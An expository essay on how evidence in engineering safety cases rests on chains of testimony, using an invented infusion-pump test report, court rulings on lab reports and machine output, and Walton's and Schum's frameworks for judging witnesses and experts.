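# Who vouches for the evidence in a safety case: finding and checking the chain of reports behind each item

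## What is a safety case, and what counts as evidence in one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants, oil platforms, military equipment, cars and medical devices, often because a regulator or customer will not accept the system without one. The evidence includes test results, operating logs and analysis reports. Nearly all of these items are somebody's account of work the reader did not see, though readers can easily mistake them for plain facts. If an account is wrong or incomplete, the argument that relies on it can fail without any visible flaw.

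At Adelard, a London consultancy that writes safety cases for clients and also assesses them, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, put the evidence first in their definition: a safety case is a documented collection of evidence, which has to make a valid and convincing argument for the system's adequate safety in a particular use and setting. Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, use a British Ministry of Defence definition that starts from the other end, with a structured argument that a body of evidence supports. They also give the reason for wanting both parts: an argument without evidence has no foundation, and evidence without an argument leaves the reader to guess what it was meant to show. (Engineers also speak of assurance cases. That is the wider term, which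 covers security or reliability as well as safety.)

The explicit argument is the newer part of a safety case. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes how industries used to investigate accidents, write rules to prevent a repetition, and treat documented compliance with the rules as assurance. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, still works partly this way. It lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but doesn't explicitly explain why meeting them is enough. Rushby grants that the record is very good. When he wrote, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software of this kind. But a good record with familiar systems may not carry over to a new kind of system, so its developer has to explain why the particular evidence offered is enough.

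The developer normally writes the case or pays a consultancy to do it. In its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, lists the likely readers: companies that will install or operate the system, certification bodies, auditors, regulators, and members of the public whom the system may affect. An operator needs to know what the argument assumes about how people will use the system, while a regulator has to decide whether to approve the system. SCSC also wants the case to record known deficiencies, and expects the developer to keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. The full material can be very large, so developers commonly write a summary, called the assurance case report, that directs readers to the rest.

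### A small argument

Suppose that a manufacturer has to show that the powered doors of a new train are safe enough. A very small safety case, with invented figures, might run:

- Top claim: the doors are acceptably safe for passenger service on this line.
  - Sub-claim: the doors open while the train is moving less than once in a million operating hours. Evidence: a fault tree analysis report.
  - Sub-claim: a closing door that meets a passenger stops and reopens. Evidence: a test report.

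A fault tree is a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a door opens in motion only if the control unit sends a false unlock command while the mechanical lock that should still hold the door is broken. The false command occurs once in 10,000 operating hours, and one lock in 1,000 is broken at any given time. If the two failures are independent, the analyst can multiply 1/10,000 by 1/1,000 to get one opening in ten million operating hours, which is a tenth of the rate the sub-claim allows.

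The two sub-claims are not quite enough to establish the top claim, because doors that stay shut in a fire are also dangerous and nothing in the argument covers them. Writing the argument out helps a reader spot this kind of gap.

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from work at the University of York in the early 1990s, is one of the two most common ways to draw such an argument. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a goal is a rectangle containing a claim. A strategy is a parallelogram that describes how the lower goals support the upper one (here, "argument over each hazard of the doors"), and a solution is a circle containing a reference to an evidence item. Arrows run down from each goal to whatever supports it. Other shapes hold context and assumptions. One of SCSC's example assumptions, that the developers have identified all credible hazards,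 is missing from the door argument. SCSC also notes that GSN only documents what an author asserts, so drawing the argument does not make it true.

Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), Adelard's notation, has much the same parts as GSN under plainer names. Rushby finds that the two differ mainly in their shapes and in the direction of their arrows, which point upwards in CAE. CAE also tends to put more weight on the text that justifies each step, while GSN puts more on the overall structure.

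Both draw heavily on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s set out a general scheme for everyday and professional argument. Toulmin's data are the particular facts someone cites to support a claim. The warrant is the general way of reasoning that justifies the step from data to claim, and the backing is whatever shows that the warrant is sound. For the first sub-claim about the doors, the data would be the computed rate of one opening in ten million hours. The warrant would be that rates computed in this way are close to the rates in service, and the backing might be a comparison of earlier predictions with service records. Bishop and colleagues call the data "grounds" and equate them with the evidence in CAE, and they combine the warrant and backing into the argument.

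Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence is unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind disputes in fields such as ethics or aesthetics, where the parties may not even agree on the premises, and his scheme gives up the separation of reasoning from subject matter that makes logic useful. In logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument has to accept its conclusion. Rushby may well be right about the reasoning steps, but the choice between Toulmin and logic makes little difference on the bottom row of the diagram, because a valid argument from the computed rate doesn't help a reader who has no reason to believe that rate.

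### Three things called evidence

It is surprisingly hard to say what the bottom row of the door argument contains. Graydon and Holloway (2015), in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass*, observed that common definitions of a safety case make evidence its basis, but few of the widely cited works define the word. They found it used for three things: a process for finding something out, the information that the process yields, and the document that records that information.

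The label "fault tree analysis" on one of SCSC's specimen solutions can mean the weeks an analyst spent on the door system, the resulting figure of one opening in ten million hours, or the report in the project's files. These can go wrong separately. An analyst may leave a cause out of the tree and then report the faulty tree accurately, or the analysis may be sound but the report may contain a typing error in the figure. A reader who has only the report may be unable to detect either error.

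Graydon and Holloway also point out that an author could replace any item of evidence with more argument. Instead of citing the fault tree report, the manufacturer could argue that the tree includes every cause, that its failure rates are right and that the two failures are independent, and could cite evidence for each of these claims. A sceptic could then ask the manufacturer to replace that evidence with argument too. So the fault tree report is evidence only because the author stopped arguing there. Bishop and colleagues concede this when they allow the evidence under a claim to be a fact, an assumption, or a sub-claim with its own argument. Graydon and Holloway found that general models of informal argument give no clear guidance on when an author should stop. Lawyers handle the same difficulty with practical rules made for their own field, and Graydon and Holloway wanted something comparable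 for safety engineering.

Holloway returned to the subject with a group from NASA, the aircraft company Joby Aviation and the University of Glasgow. In *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) argue that nothing is evidence by itself. A rock on the floor beyond a broken window is evidence that a rock broke the window, but for someone asking a different question, it is evidence that a rock scratched the floor. They therefore rewrite every appeal to evidence as a small argument, with a statement X about the item, a conclusion Y, and the background beliefs that make X a good reason for Y. To find those beliefs, they imagine a smart, well-informed opponent who accepts X but denies Y, and ask what else this opponent might believe.

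One of their cases is the hazard assessment for an aircraft. X is that somebody has conducted the assessment, and Y is that the aircraft's hazards are known and adequately described. The opponent might suspect that inexperienced staff did the work, or that the designers changed the aircraft afterwards. The argument therefore needs further premises, including that appropriate personnel did the assessment by standard practice and worked from an accurate specification. Even with these premises, McCardel and colleagues conclude only that Y is "very likely" true.

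This is a good way to bring out beliefs that the word "evidence" hides, but the imagined opponent always grants X, so it doesn't address someone who doubts that the assessment took place as described. McCardel and colleagues leave deeper analysis to future papers, but they do remark that there can be evidence of evidence. The rock's position on the floor is evidence, and a photograph of the rock, or a witness's statement about it, is evidence of that evidence. The reader of a safety case mostly sees this second kind.

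### The smallest claim an item can support

Someone has to write X down as a sentence before anyone can check it. Sun and Kelly (2012), in *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases*, call this sentence an evidence assertion: a minimal assertion, drawn from the item's source data, that links the evidence to the argument.

For the train doors, the document is the fault tree report. A document can be out of date or missing, but it is neither true nor false. The evidence assertion is that the analysis gave a rate of one opening in ten million operating hours, which is false if the analysis gave a different figure. The sub-claim it supports is that the doors open in motion less than once in a million hours. This sub-claim could be false even if the evidence assertion is true. For instance, if one electrical fault can both break the lock and trigger the false command, the analyst should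 not have multiplied the two rates.

SCSC adopted the idea in its GSN standard. An author who starts from existing evidence asks what each item demonstrates and writes the answer as an "evidence assertion" goal directly above the solution. According to SCSC, the subject of such a goal is the evidence, not the property of the system. SCSC's own examples don't always follow this. The goal above a failure modes analysis is that the analysts identified no catastrophic single failures, which is a statement about what the analysis found. But the goal above a fault tree analysis is that the failure rate for some hazard is 1E-5 per hour (one in 100,000), which is a statement about the system. The slip is easy to make, but a goal worded this way doesn't mention the analysis, so readers are less likely to ask who did it.

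A single document can yield several evidence assertions, and SCSC advises authors to tie each one to the part of the document that supports it. In its example, the conclusions of a fault tree report support the failure rate, while the introduction supports the assertion that the analysts worked to a company standard. A sentence in an introduction is rather weak support for an assertion about how people behaved. SCSC partly recognises this, noting that when authors check back down a finished structure, they may find that the argument also needs to show the competence of whoever did the fault tree analysis.

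### Where the diagram stops

Once the evidence assertions are in place, the door diagram is complete under GSN, and each branch ends in a circle containing the name of a document. The reader's grounds for belief extend beyond what the diagram shows. Nair and colleagues point out that an author who cites an item asserts that it is good enough to support the claim, and that in current practice the reasons for thinking so remain implicit. When they questioned safety experts about their overall opinions of a body of evidence, they found that the opinions rested on such things as the process and techniques behind it and the people involved. In one of their examples of what can go wrong, a tester tests a different version of the system without noticing. The report of those tests could look just like a correct one.

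SCSC recommends that competent and authorised people compile or approve the evidence, and Bishop and colleagues propose a second tree of claims about the quality of the safety case itself, separate from the claims about the system. But if a circle holds only a reference, the reader can't tell from it who those people are or how they came to know what they reported. Most readers also can't redo the work behind the evidence, such as a fault tree, so they have to take the analyst's word for the result. Sun (2012), in *Establishing Confidence in Safety Assessment Evidence*, warned that the models behind safety assessments were growing more complicated and obscure, with too little guidance on how to understand and evaluate them.

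Taking someone's word in this way means relying on testimony, which is a statement that the reader accepts because of who made it, without having checked it. McCardel and colleagues list testimony as one form of evidence alongside documents and recordings. The definition here is broader and includes a signed analysis report, since its authors vouch for what it contains. Those authors usually relied on other people too. A testimony chain is the series of statements, each relying on the one before, that connects what happened to the evidence item as cited. Each statement is a link, and each link has a speaker and a basis for what the speaker says.

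Part of the chain behind the fault tree might start with maintenance fitters on older trains, who write down each broken lock they find. A reliability engineer at the lock manufacturer counts the entries and states that one lock in 1,000 is broken at any given time. The door analyst puts that figure into the tree and reports the result, and a safety engineer cites the report. None of these people has ever seen a door open on a moving train, and only the fitters have seen a broken lock. If the fitters routinely replaced broken locks without writing them down, the figure of one in 1,000 is too low, and so is the rate at the top of the tree, even though the engineer's count and the analyst's multiplication were correct.

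## What does a test report ask its reader to take on someone's word?

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets, and its overdose alarm should sound if the drug flows too fast. Suppose the safety case for a new pump cites a report for the claim "all 400 overdose-alarm tests passed on software build 3.2". (The pump, report and figures are invented.) This evidence assertion reads like a plain fact about a machine.

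The laboratory's test plan listed 400 tests. For each one, a tester made the pump run too fast, and a test rig with a flow meter, a microphone and a computer recorded whether the alarm sounded in time. In 12 tests the rig recorded no alarm. An analyst blamed the rig, the tester repeated those 12 tests, and this time the alarm sounded. So the laboratory made 412 runs and set 12 aside, and the report mentions only the 400 that passed.

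The analyst may have been right, since a loose microphone cable could produce this pattern. But so could an alarm that fails occasionally, because it would probably sound on the second attempt. A reader can't tell from the report that anyone had to choose between these explanations.

### Six links

Six links connect the runs to the safety case, in this order:

| Link | Assertion | What the speaker could have observed | What stays hidden if the link is wrong |
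|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | The pump ran build 3.2, and the tester followed the procedure | The version number on the pump's screen, and her own actions | The results belong to another build, or to an easier test |
| Rig's log | These runs took place at these times, with these results | Only what reached the flow meter and the microphone | A badly placed microphone, or a wrong rule for deciding what counts as a pass |
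| Analyst | The 12 runs failed because of the rig | The log, and the state of the rig afterwards | An alarm that sometimes fails |
| Report's author | The summary leaves out nothing that matters | The records that colleagues passed on | The 12 runs, and any others that never reached the author |
| Approver | A competent person has reviewed the report | The report, and the log if he opened it | A review that went no further than the report |
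| Safety-case author | The result applies to the pump on sale | The report, and the product's parts list and software version | A difference between the two pumps, such as a quieter loudspeaker |

The tester was present at the runs, but she probably relied on the rig's oracle, the rule that decides whether each test passed. Nair and colleagues give a faulty oracle as one reason why test evidence may fail to support a safety claim. If this rig's oracle counted any beep as an overdose alarm, a low-battery warning would be enough to pass the test.

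The analyst could only read the log and inspect the cable the next morning, and a cable that is loose in the morning may have been tight during the run. He might have concluded only that the rig was probably at fault. The report's author left out the 12 runs, so readers can't see that there was any doubt about them.

The approver's signature adds less assurance than it seems to, because it doesn't show whether he read only the report or also spent a day checking the log. If he read only the report, he could check its wording and arithmetic, but he couldn't question 12 runs it didn't mention.

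The safety-case author, by contrast, vouches that a result for the tested pump also holds for the pump on sale. Nair and colleagues would class this as a question of the evidence's appropriateness, which they treat separately from its trustworthiness. An honest, accurate report on build 3.2 may be of little use for a product that ships with build 3.3.

### A real report taken apart

Safety reports rarely show whose word they rely on at each step, but some official forms do. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the main evidence against a driver was a laboratory report that put his blood alcohol at 0.21 grams per hundred millilitres, above the 0.16 threshold for the more serious drink-driving charge. The report form had separate blocks for the police officer who watched the blood draw, the nurse who drew the blood, the employee who took in the sample, the analyst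 who tested it and the examiner who reviewed the analysis.

The prosecution did not call the analyst, who was on unpaid leave for a reason the prosecution did not disclose. Instead, it called a colleague who knew the machine and the laboratory's procedures but had not seen the test. New Mexico's highest court accepted this, reasoning that the analyst had merely copied a number from the machine.

The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that its number matched the report's, and that he had followed a set protocol. None of this could be checked from the machine's data, and the colleague could not say what the analyst had seen or done. The analyst had left the remarks section blank, although he was instructed to note anything that might affect the validity of the result, and the majority read the blank space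 as a statement that nothing had affected it.

As an example of human error, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a Colorado laboratory that had produced at least 206 flawed blood-alcohol readings in three years because an analyst had added the wrong amount of a reference chemical, which made the machine read too high. The Court also quoted a figure that 93% of errors in such tests are human errors made before or after the machine analyzes the sample. That figure comes from a manual for lawyers who attack and defend drink-driving tests, so it deserves some caution. The ruling concerned a defendant's right to question witnesses, which applies however reliable the report is. Engineers needn't adopt the courtroom rule, but they can examine each part of a report in the same way.

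### Done correctly, and reported completely

Someone who reads "All 400 tests passed" may not separate the claim that the laboratory did the work correctly from the claim that it reported everything relevant. Either claim can be false while the other is true. For example, a laboratory could list every run but have tested the wrong build, and the pump laboratory may have carried out all its runs properly but left 12 of them out.

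The omission could matter a good deal. An alarm that fails 0.75% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing 400 independent tests in a row (0.9925^400 ≈ 0.05). So a reader who sees 400 passes and no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate under test conditions is below about 0.75%. If one of the 12 runs was a real alarm failure, that limit rises to about 1.2%. If all 12 were, the alarm failed in 2.9% of runs, nearly four times the limit the report appears to support.

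If a test report contains an error, the reader has a statement to check. A reader who doubts the words "build 3.2" can look for the version number in the laboratory's other records, and one who doubts a particular test can ask someone to repeat it. An omission gives the reader nothing to check, so if a laboratory ran 412 tests and left 12 out, its report could match, word for word, that of a laboratory that ran only 400 tests without any trouble. A reader could discover the difference only from something outside the report, such as run numbers in the rig's log that go up to 412.

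The people in the chain also find it hard to vouch for completeness. The tester saw each run she made, but nobody can see that there were no others. The report's author can say from her own knowledge, at most, that she went through the records she had and left out nothing important. Her claim depends on what her colleagues gave her and on what she thought important.

She need not have been dishonest. Many engineers would say that a run with a broken microphone never tested the alarm and doesn't belong in the results. That is reasonable if the microphone was broken, but leaving the runs out hides that judgement as well as the data. If the report had listed "412 runs, of which 12 set aside as rig faults", the reader would at least have known what to ask about. The blank remarks section on the New Mexico form falls between these two cases, because the form shows that the analyst had been told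 to mention problems.

### Logs and analysis reports

A log can have these difficulties too. Equipment writes it as events happen, but people decide what the equipment records and how much of the log the reader sees. Suppose the pump's manufacturer also cites a log from a six-month hospital trial of 30 pumps, with the summary "no overdose incidents were found".

An engineer configured the pumps to record an event only if the flow exceeded the set rate by 20%. A hospital technician switched on logging one pump at a time. Someone at the manufacturer filtered out everything recorded during cleaning, and a colleague exported the rest to a spreadsheet. The log may not record any of these people's decisions. The spreadsheet would show no problem even if a patient had received 15% too much of a drug, the technician had missed a pump, an overdose had occurred while a pump was wrongly marked as being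 cleaned, or the export had stopped a month early.

"No incidents were found" is therefore partly a claim about how well someone looked. Suppose five overdoses occurred in the trial. If the logging and the later search had a 90% chance of catching each one independently, they would miss all five only one time in 100,000, so a clean result would be strong evidence that there had not been five. If the chance of catching each was only 20%, they would miss all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the summary would read the same.

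A hazard log, a running list of the dangers people have identified in a system, has the same weakness. In their worked example, Nair and colleagues cite one as evidence for the claim that the developers have identified and recorded all hazards. The log can show which hazards the developers thought of, but someone has to vouch for how thoroughly they searched for any others.

A reader with enough time and skill can repeat the calculations in an analysis report, but can't check a test the same way because the laboratory runs are over. Much of what the reader of an analysis takes on trust is in the choices made before it began. Suppose a report on the pump concludes that no single component failure can cause an overdose.

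The project manager may have limited the scope to the pump's electronics, which leaves out the list of drug doses that the hospital loads into the pump. The inputs may have come from a supplier's drawing of last year's circuit board. The analysis may assume that a nurse responds to an alarm within two minutes because a colleague in marketing said so. The analyst could reason correctly from all this and still reach a conclusion that doesn't hold on the ward. Reports often introduce such choices with phrases like "it was assumed that", which leave out who assumed it and why.

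Sun proposed comparing different safety models of the same system to find inconsistencies. If one analysis of the pump used last year's circuit board and another used this year's, the comparison could expose the mistake. It wouldn't expose an error in the two-minute figure if both analysts had accepted that figure from the same colleague.

### Is machine output testimony?

The rig's log is the only entry in the table of links without a person. The reader, who did not hear the alarm, believes the log's record of each run much as they would believe a witness. But testimony depends on who gives it, and it is odd to treat a test rig as a speaker.

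Courts have had to take a position on this because they have a special rule for people's statements, the hearsay rule. It has many exceptions, but it generally excludes statements made outside the courtroom when someone offers them as proof that they are true, partly because nobody can question the absent speaker.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, Kozinski (2015) held for a US federal appeals court that the hearsay rule does not cover a machine's output. Border agents had arrested a man who said he was still in Mexico at the time. One agent had recorded the coordinates with a GPS device, and the prosecution showed a Google Earth image with a marker at those coordinates, north of the border. Kozinski agreed that the marker was a clear assertion, and that it would have been hearsay if someone had placed and labelled it by hand. But the judges typed in the coordinates themselves and got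 an identical marker. They concluded that the program had placed it, and the rule covers only what people assert.

Kozinski accepted that machines malfunction and that people tamper with them, but left those problems to the separate rules on authentication. If the other side objects under those rules, whoever offers the output has to show that the machine is reliable and correctly calibrated, and that its input data are accurate. A programmer or a regular user of the program could testify to its reliability. Nobody had to in this case, because the defence had objected only on hearsay grounds.

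Some judges treat a machine's output as a statement by the people who run it. The dissent in *United States v. Washington*, a 2007 appeal about blood tests, took this view of data from the laboratory's instruments because the technicians had helped to produce them. The majority held that the data were not the technicians' statements.

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, treats a machine that reports events as a source whose credibility needs testing. She points out that designing or running such a machine is different from witnessing the events. She compares a programmer to the PhD adviser of an expert witness, who influenced the expert's opinion but did not give it. She also thinks it a mistake to treat machine output as just another physical object. Jurors can look at a bloodstained knife and draw their own conclusions, but they can't tell from a number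 whether a machine produced it properly.

She groups the possible failures under the name "black box dangers". A machine can report something false because of its design, as when Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to give misleading figures in emissions tests. It can give a correct reading that misleads, like a thermometer placed in front of an air-conditioning duct. It can also get its analysis wrong. An expert who examined the code of a breath-alcohol tester used in New Jersey counted 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect the reading. (He couldn't say with reasonable certainty that they had, and a reviewing court did not exclude the results.)

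Roth also describes a murder case in which two programs analysed the same DNA data. One found no statistical support for a match with the suspect, and the other calculated that he was 300,000 times more likely than a random person to have contributed to the sample. Such results are hard to treat as simple instrument readings. Roth accepts that a thermometer or a clock carries much less risk, because its workings are simple and open to inspection. The risk from a test rig could fall almost anywhere between that of a thermometer and that of a DNA program, depending on how much its software does before it writes "pass".

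US law has not settled whether machine-generated evidence should be treated like expert testimony. In 2025 a committee on the federal rules of evidence proposed Rule 707, whose text Bexis (2025) reprints on a law blog. The rule would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the standard for expert testimony. In *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), one lawyer objected that the proposal starts from a flawed premise, because AI outputs are not testimony and express no human opinion. The committee's parent body sent the rule back for revision and further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

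For a log in a safety case, the two views lead to many of the same questions. On Kozinski's view the rig's log isn't anyone's statement, but the manufacturer may still have to show that the rig was reliable, that someone had calibrated it and that its inputs were right. It would normally use certificates and statements from people to show this. Showing that the file came from the rig isn't enough, since a genuine log can still be wrong. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a criticism that one of the legal rules on authentication conflates whether an item is genuine with whether it is reliable.

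Roth would ask for more, because she warns that human witnesses who repeat a machine's output can create "a veneer of scrutiny" while nobody examines the machine. A technician who vouches for the rig's calibration may know nothing about the oracle in its software, so a reader would also want to know how the manufacturer tested that software. Roth's other safeguards include quality-control logs, such as a system in which breath-testing machines automatically send their results to a data centre that the state reviews. A similar arrangement for the pump rig would have made it much harder for 12 runs to go unnoticed.

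It seems simplest to use "testimony" only for people, while examining the rig as carefully as Roth suggests. She thinks the label should depend on whether it helps people reach accurate decisions, and that nobody has to settle whether machines think.

Her distinction between a source and a conduit may be more useful in practice. A conduit only stores or passes on what a person has said, as an email system does. One log can contain both kinds of information. The rig itself measured the alarm's sound, but the tester may have typed "3.2" into a box on the rig's screen before the first run, and the software may have copied it into every entry. If so, the build number in all 412 entries only repeats what the tester typed. If the rig had read the version directly from the pump, the log could have shown that the tester was wrong.

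## When is someone's word a good reason to accept an evidence item?

If the tester typed the build number into the rig, everyone who later reads "build 3.2" in the log is taking her word for it. In *Witness Testimony as Argumentation* (2010), the philosopher Douglas Walton describes a philosophical tradition going back to Plato that dismissed witnesses as unreliable and subjective. Walton thought this too sweeping. In *Argumentation Schemes*, Walton, Reed and Macagno point out that courts now depend heavily on experts in fields such as ballistics and DNA, so it doesn't help to condemn all such testimony, and the difficulty is to tell strong cases from weak ones.

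Walton described argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning, each with premises, a conclusion and a list of critical questions that probe its weak points. Three of his schemes deal with a speaker who asserts some statement, A, and each has the conclusion that A is true. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) sets out the scheme for experts. A review of his book *Witness Testimony Evidence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews restates the premises of the scheme for witnesses.

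| Scheme | Premises | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Position to know | The speaker is in a position to know whether A is true; the speaker asserts A | Is the speaker really in that position? Is the speaker honest and reliable? Did the speaker in fact assert A? |
| Witness testimony | The witness is in a position to know whether A is true; the witness is telling the truth as she knows it; the witness states A | Does the account agree with itself, with the known facts and with what other witnesses say? Is the witness biased? How plausible is A? |
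| Expert opinion | The speaker is an expert in some subject; A belongs to that subject; the speaker asserts A | How credible is the speaker as an expert? Is A in the speaker's own field? What exactly did the speaker say that implies A? Is the speaker personally reliable? Do other experts agree? What evidence does the speaker have? |

The simplest scheme relies on a source who is in a position to know, such as a passer-by who knows the streets and tells a visitor the way to City Hall. As Mizrahi (2019) points out, such a source doesn't have to be an expert. The witness scheme makes the speaker's honesty a premise, so anyone who relies on a witness is also asserting that the witness is truthful.

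### Sorting the people behind the pump report

The pump tester's word fits the position-to-know scheme, or the witness scheme if someone disputes it. She stood beside the pump and could read its version number, and she doesn't need to understand how the alarm works to report that number. A reader would want to know whether she looked at the screen before every run or only before the first, and whether any other record shows the same version.

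The expert scheme applies to the analyst who set aside 12 runs, because he inferred the rig fault and didn't see it happen. A reader who treated him as a witness might establish that he was honest but never ask what evidence he had for the inference. The question about his field covers alarm software as well as microphones, because by blaming the rig he also ruled out a fault in the pump.

Walton's longest example shows that an expert's observation can be correct even when the conclusion the expert draws from it is not justified. In 1985 the J. Paul Getty Museum paid seven million dollars for a marble statue of a youth, supposedly Greek and about 2,500 years old. Stanley Margolis, a geologist, found that magnesium had leached out of the statue's surface. He concluded that this could happen only over many centuries, so no forger could have made the statue. In the 1990s Miriam Kastner, a marine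 chemist, produced the same change in a laboratory. Margolis's observation was still correct, but it no longer ruled out a forgery. The museum later labelled the statue "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

The approver may fit none of the schemes if he only read the report. He may be an expert on alarm tests, but his expertise adds nothing unless he used it to form his own judgement about these tests.

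The position-to-know scheme applies to the report's author only for the records she received. The safety-case author gives an expert opinion when he says that a result for the tested pump also holds for the pump on sale. The relevant field of expertise depends on how the two pumps differ. If the pump on sale has a quieter loudspeaker, the field is acoustics. The rig's log is not a person's statement, so for the log the schemes apply only to the people who vouch for the rig and its software.

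### Who has to answer a critical question?

These arguments are defeasible, meaning they hold for now but may fail when someone learns more. On the standard account described by Godden and Walton (2007), a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and it is then up to an objector to respond.

An objector can attack either the conclusion or the reason for it. Walton illustrates this with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. If the viewer then learns that a red light is shining on it, its appearance is no longer a reason, although it may still be red. Similarly, if an engineer finds a record inside the pump showing that the alarm never went off in the 12 runs, the analyst was wrong. If she finds only that he never examined the cable, he may still be right, but his word is no longer a reason to think so.

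Walton's basic rule is that an argument from expert opinion lapses when someone asks a critical question, and stands again once its proponent answers adequately. If this rule were applied strictly, a critic could hold up any argument by asking questions forever. Walton and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon later decided that the burden of proof should depend on the question, and they built this distinction into Carneades, a program for modelling arguments. If a critic asks what evidence an expert has, the proponent must produce some or the argument fails. But a critic who suggests that the expert is personally unreliable, or that other experts disagree, must give support for that. Until then, the proponent can just reply that the expert is reliable.

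Walton seems to have divided the questions differently for witnesses. According to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, challenging a witness's trustworthiness defeats the testimony unless the proponent responds, but a critic who alleges an inconsistency has to show it.

The choice of rule matters a good deal in a safety review because the manufacturer holds the staff records, the full log and the history of earlier mistakes. A reviewer who must first produce evidence of unreliability may have no way to get it. It seems fairer to apply the stricter rule to everyone in the chain, so that whoever holds the records has to answer. But a hostile reviewer could then delay a sound product with endless questions, so a regulator would have to set some limit.

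Good answers may also prove less than they seem to. Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, objects that Walton never developed his schemes systematically enough for them to lead to true beliefs, and that many of them are therefore fallacious. The objection has some force, because the analyst could have good answers to all six expert questions and still be wrong about a third of rig faults. Walton says that an argument grows stronger as its proponent answers more questions, but he doesn't say by how much, and he admits that he has no settled way to model how one argument adds to or subtracts from the weight of another. So the schemes help more with finding out what to ask than with deciding how much to believe.

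Some critics go further. Walton cites David Freedman, a journalist who collected mistaken expert pronouncements and concluded that about two thirds of the findings in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong. In earlier work that Walton discusses, Mizrahi argued that appeals to expert opinion are generally weak because experts did only slightly better than chance in the studies he cited. Walton replies that Mizrahi has reduced the scheme to "an expert says so, therefore it is true", which leaves out the expert's field and evidence. This answers Mizrahi's objection to the scheme, but a reviewer still has reason to ask how often a particular kind of expert is right.

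Testimony can't justify more confidence than the expert expressed (Botting, 2018, *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*). If the analyst wrote that the rig was "probably" at fault, nobody further along the chain can use his word to show that it certainly was.

### Five ways for one speaker to be wrong

Walton warns that "credibility" can mean either how much an expert knows or how reliable the expert is. David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, separated the two in his tests for a human source. A source is competent if she could observe the matter (access) and knew what she was observing (understanding). She is credible if she is truthful, objective and accurate in her observation.

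In *Knowledge, probability, and credibility* (1989), Schum treats the assessment of a source as a cascade, a series of inferences that each start from the result of the one before. When the tester states that the pump ran build 3.2, a reader must first infer that she believed it, which depends on her truthfulness. The reader must then infer that she based this belief on what she saw, not on what she expected or wanted, which depends on her objectivity. Finally, the reader must infer that what she saw was correct.

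Applied to the tester, the five tests lead to quite different faults:

- Access: she may have been on a break when a colleague restarted the pump, which could have changed the build.
- Understanding: she may not have known that the screen shows the version of the display software, with the alarm's version on another page.
- Truthfulness: she may have known that the build was wrong and written "3.2" to avoid repeating a week's work.
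- Objectivity: she may have installed 3.2 herself on Monday and gone on "seeing" it on Thursday, after someone had loaded 3.1.
- Accuracy: the screen may have been so scratched that she misread the number.

Only one of these involves a lie, so a reader who is satisfied that she is honest has ruled out only that one. The objectivity fault is probably the hardest to find by questioning her, since she would sincerely say that she had looked, but a photograph of the screen from Thursday would reveal it.

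### Should a reviewer begin with trust?

A reviewer can use Schum's tests to decide what to look into, but not what to believe before looking. Philosophers have argued about that since the eighteenth century. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls the underlying difficulty the vulnerability problem: the hearer depends on the sincerity and reliability of other people, often strangers, and seems to have no evidence except their word.

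David Hume held that we should believe what people tell us only as far as experience has shown that such reports are usually true. His followers, called reductionists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, think that trust in testimony has to rest on other sources of knowledge, such as perception, memory and inference. The main objection is that hardly anyone has the experience they require. A person can check only a tiny part of what she hears, and she often checks it by asking somebody else.

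Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that people naturally believe what others tell them and are right to do so unless they have a reason not to. He argued that if we had to justify our trust first, only a small fraction of the beliefs we get from others would be justified. Some modern writers apply the same default to argument, including *A Critical-Rationalist Approach To Premise Acceptability* (2010), which holds that we need a reason to reject an assertion but not to accept one. The main objection to Reid is that default trust makes people gullible, because a hearer wants accurate information while a speaker wants to influence the hearer, and these aims often conflict.

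Reid's argument is strong where checking is impossible or would take far too much effort, as for a child learning to talk or the visitor looking for City Hall. It is much weaker for a safety reviewer, who has a limited number of speakers to consider, has time set aside for the work and can often insist on answers.

Default trust also works badly with omissions like the 12 missing runs, because the reader has no reason to doubt the report until someone asks about them.

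The speaker in a safety case also has an interest in the result, unlike a passer-by, who gains nothing by sending a visitor the wrong way. The manufacturer needs approval to sell the pump, and the laboratory may hope for more of its business. Walton cites a study by Haynes and colleagues in which Australian ministers and officials said a trustworthy outside researcher had competence, integrity and a commitment to the government's reform plans. For a safety reviewer, an expert's commitment to getting the product approved would be a reason to ask more questions.

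In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) explains why an outsider should give such interests more weight than a colleague would. An expert's peers can test the argument, so they are likely to find out if bias has distorted it. A layperson has to take the argument largely as the expert gives it, and may reasonably refuse to accept it if the expert stands to gain, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. A reviewer who can't repeat the 412 runs is in the layperson's position, even if she knows a lot about pumps.

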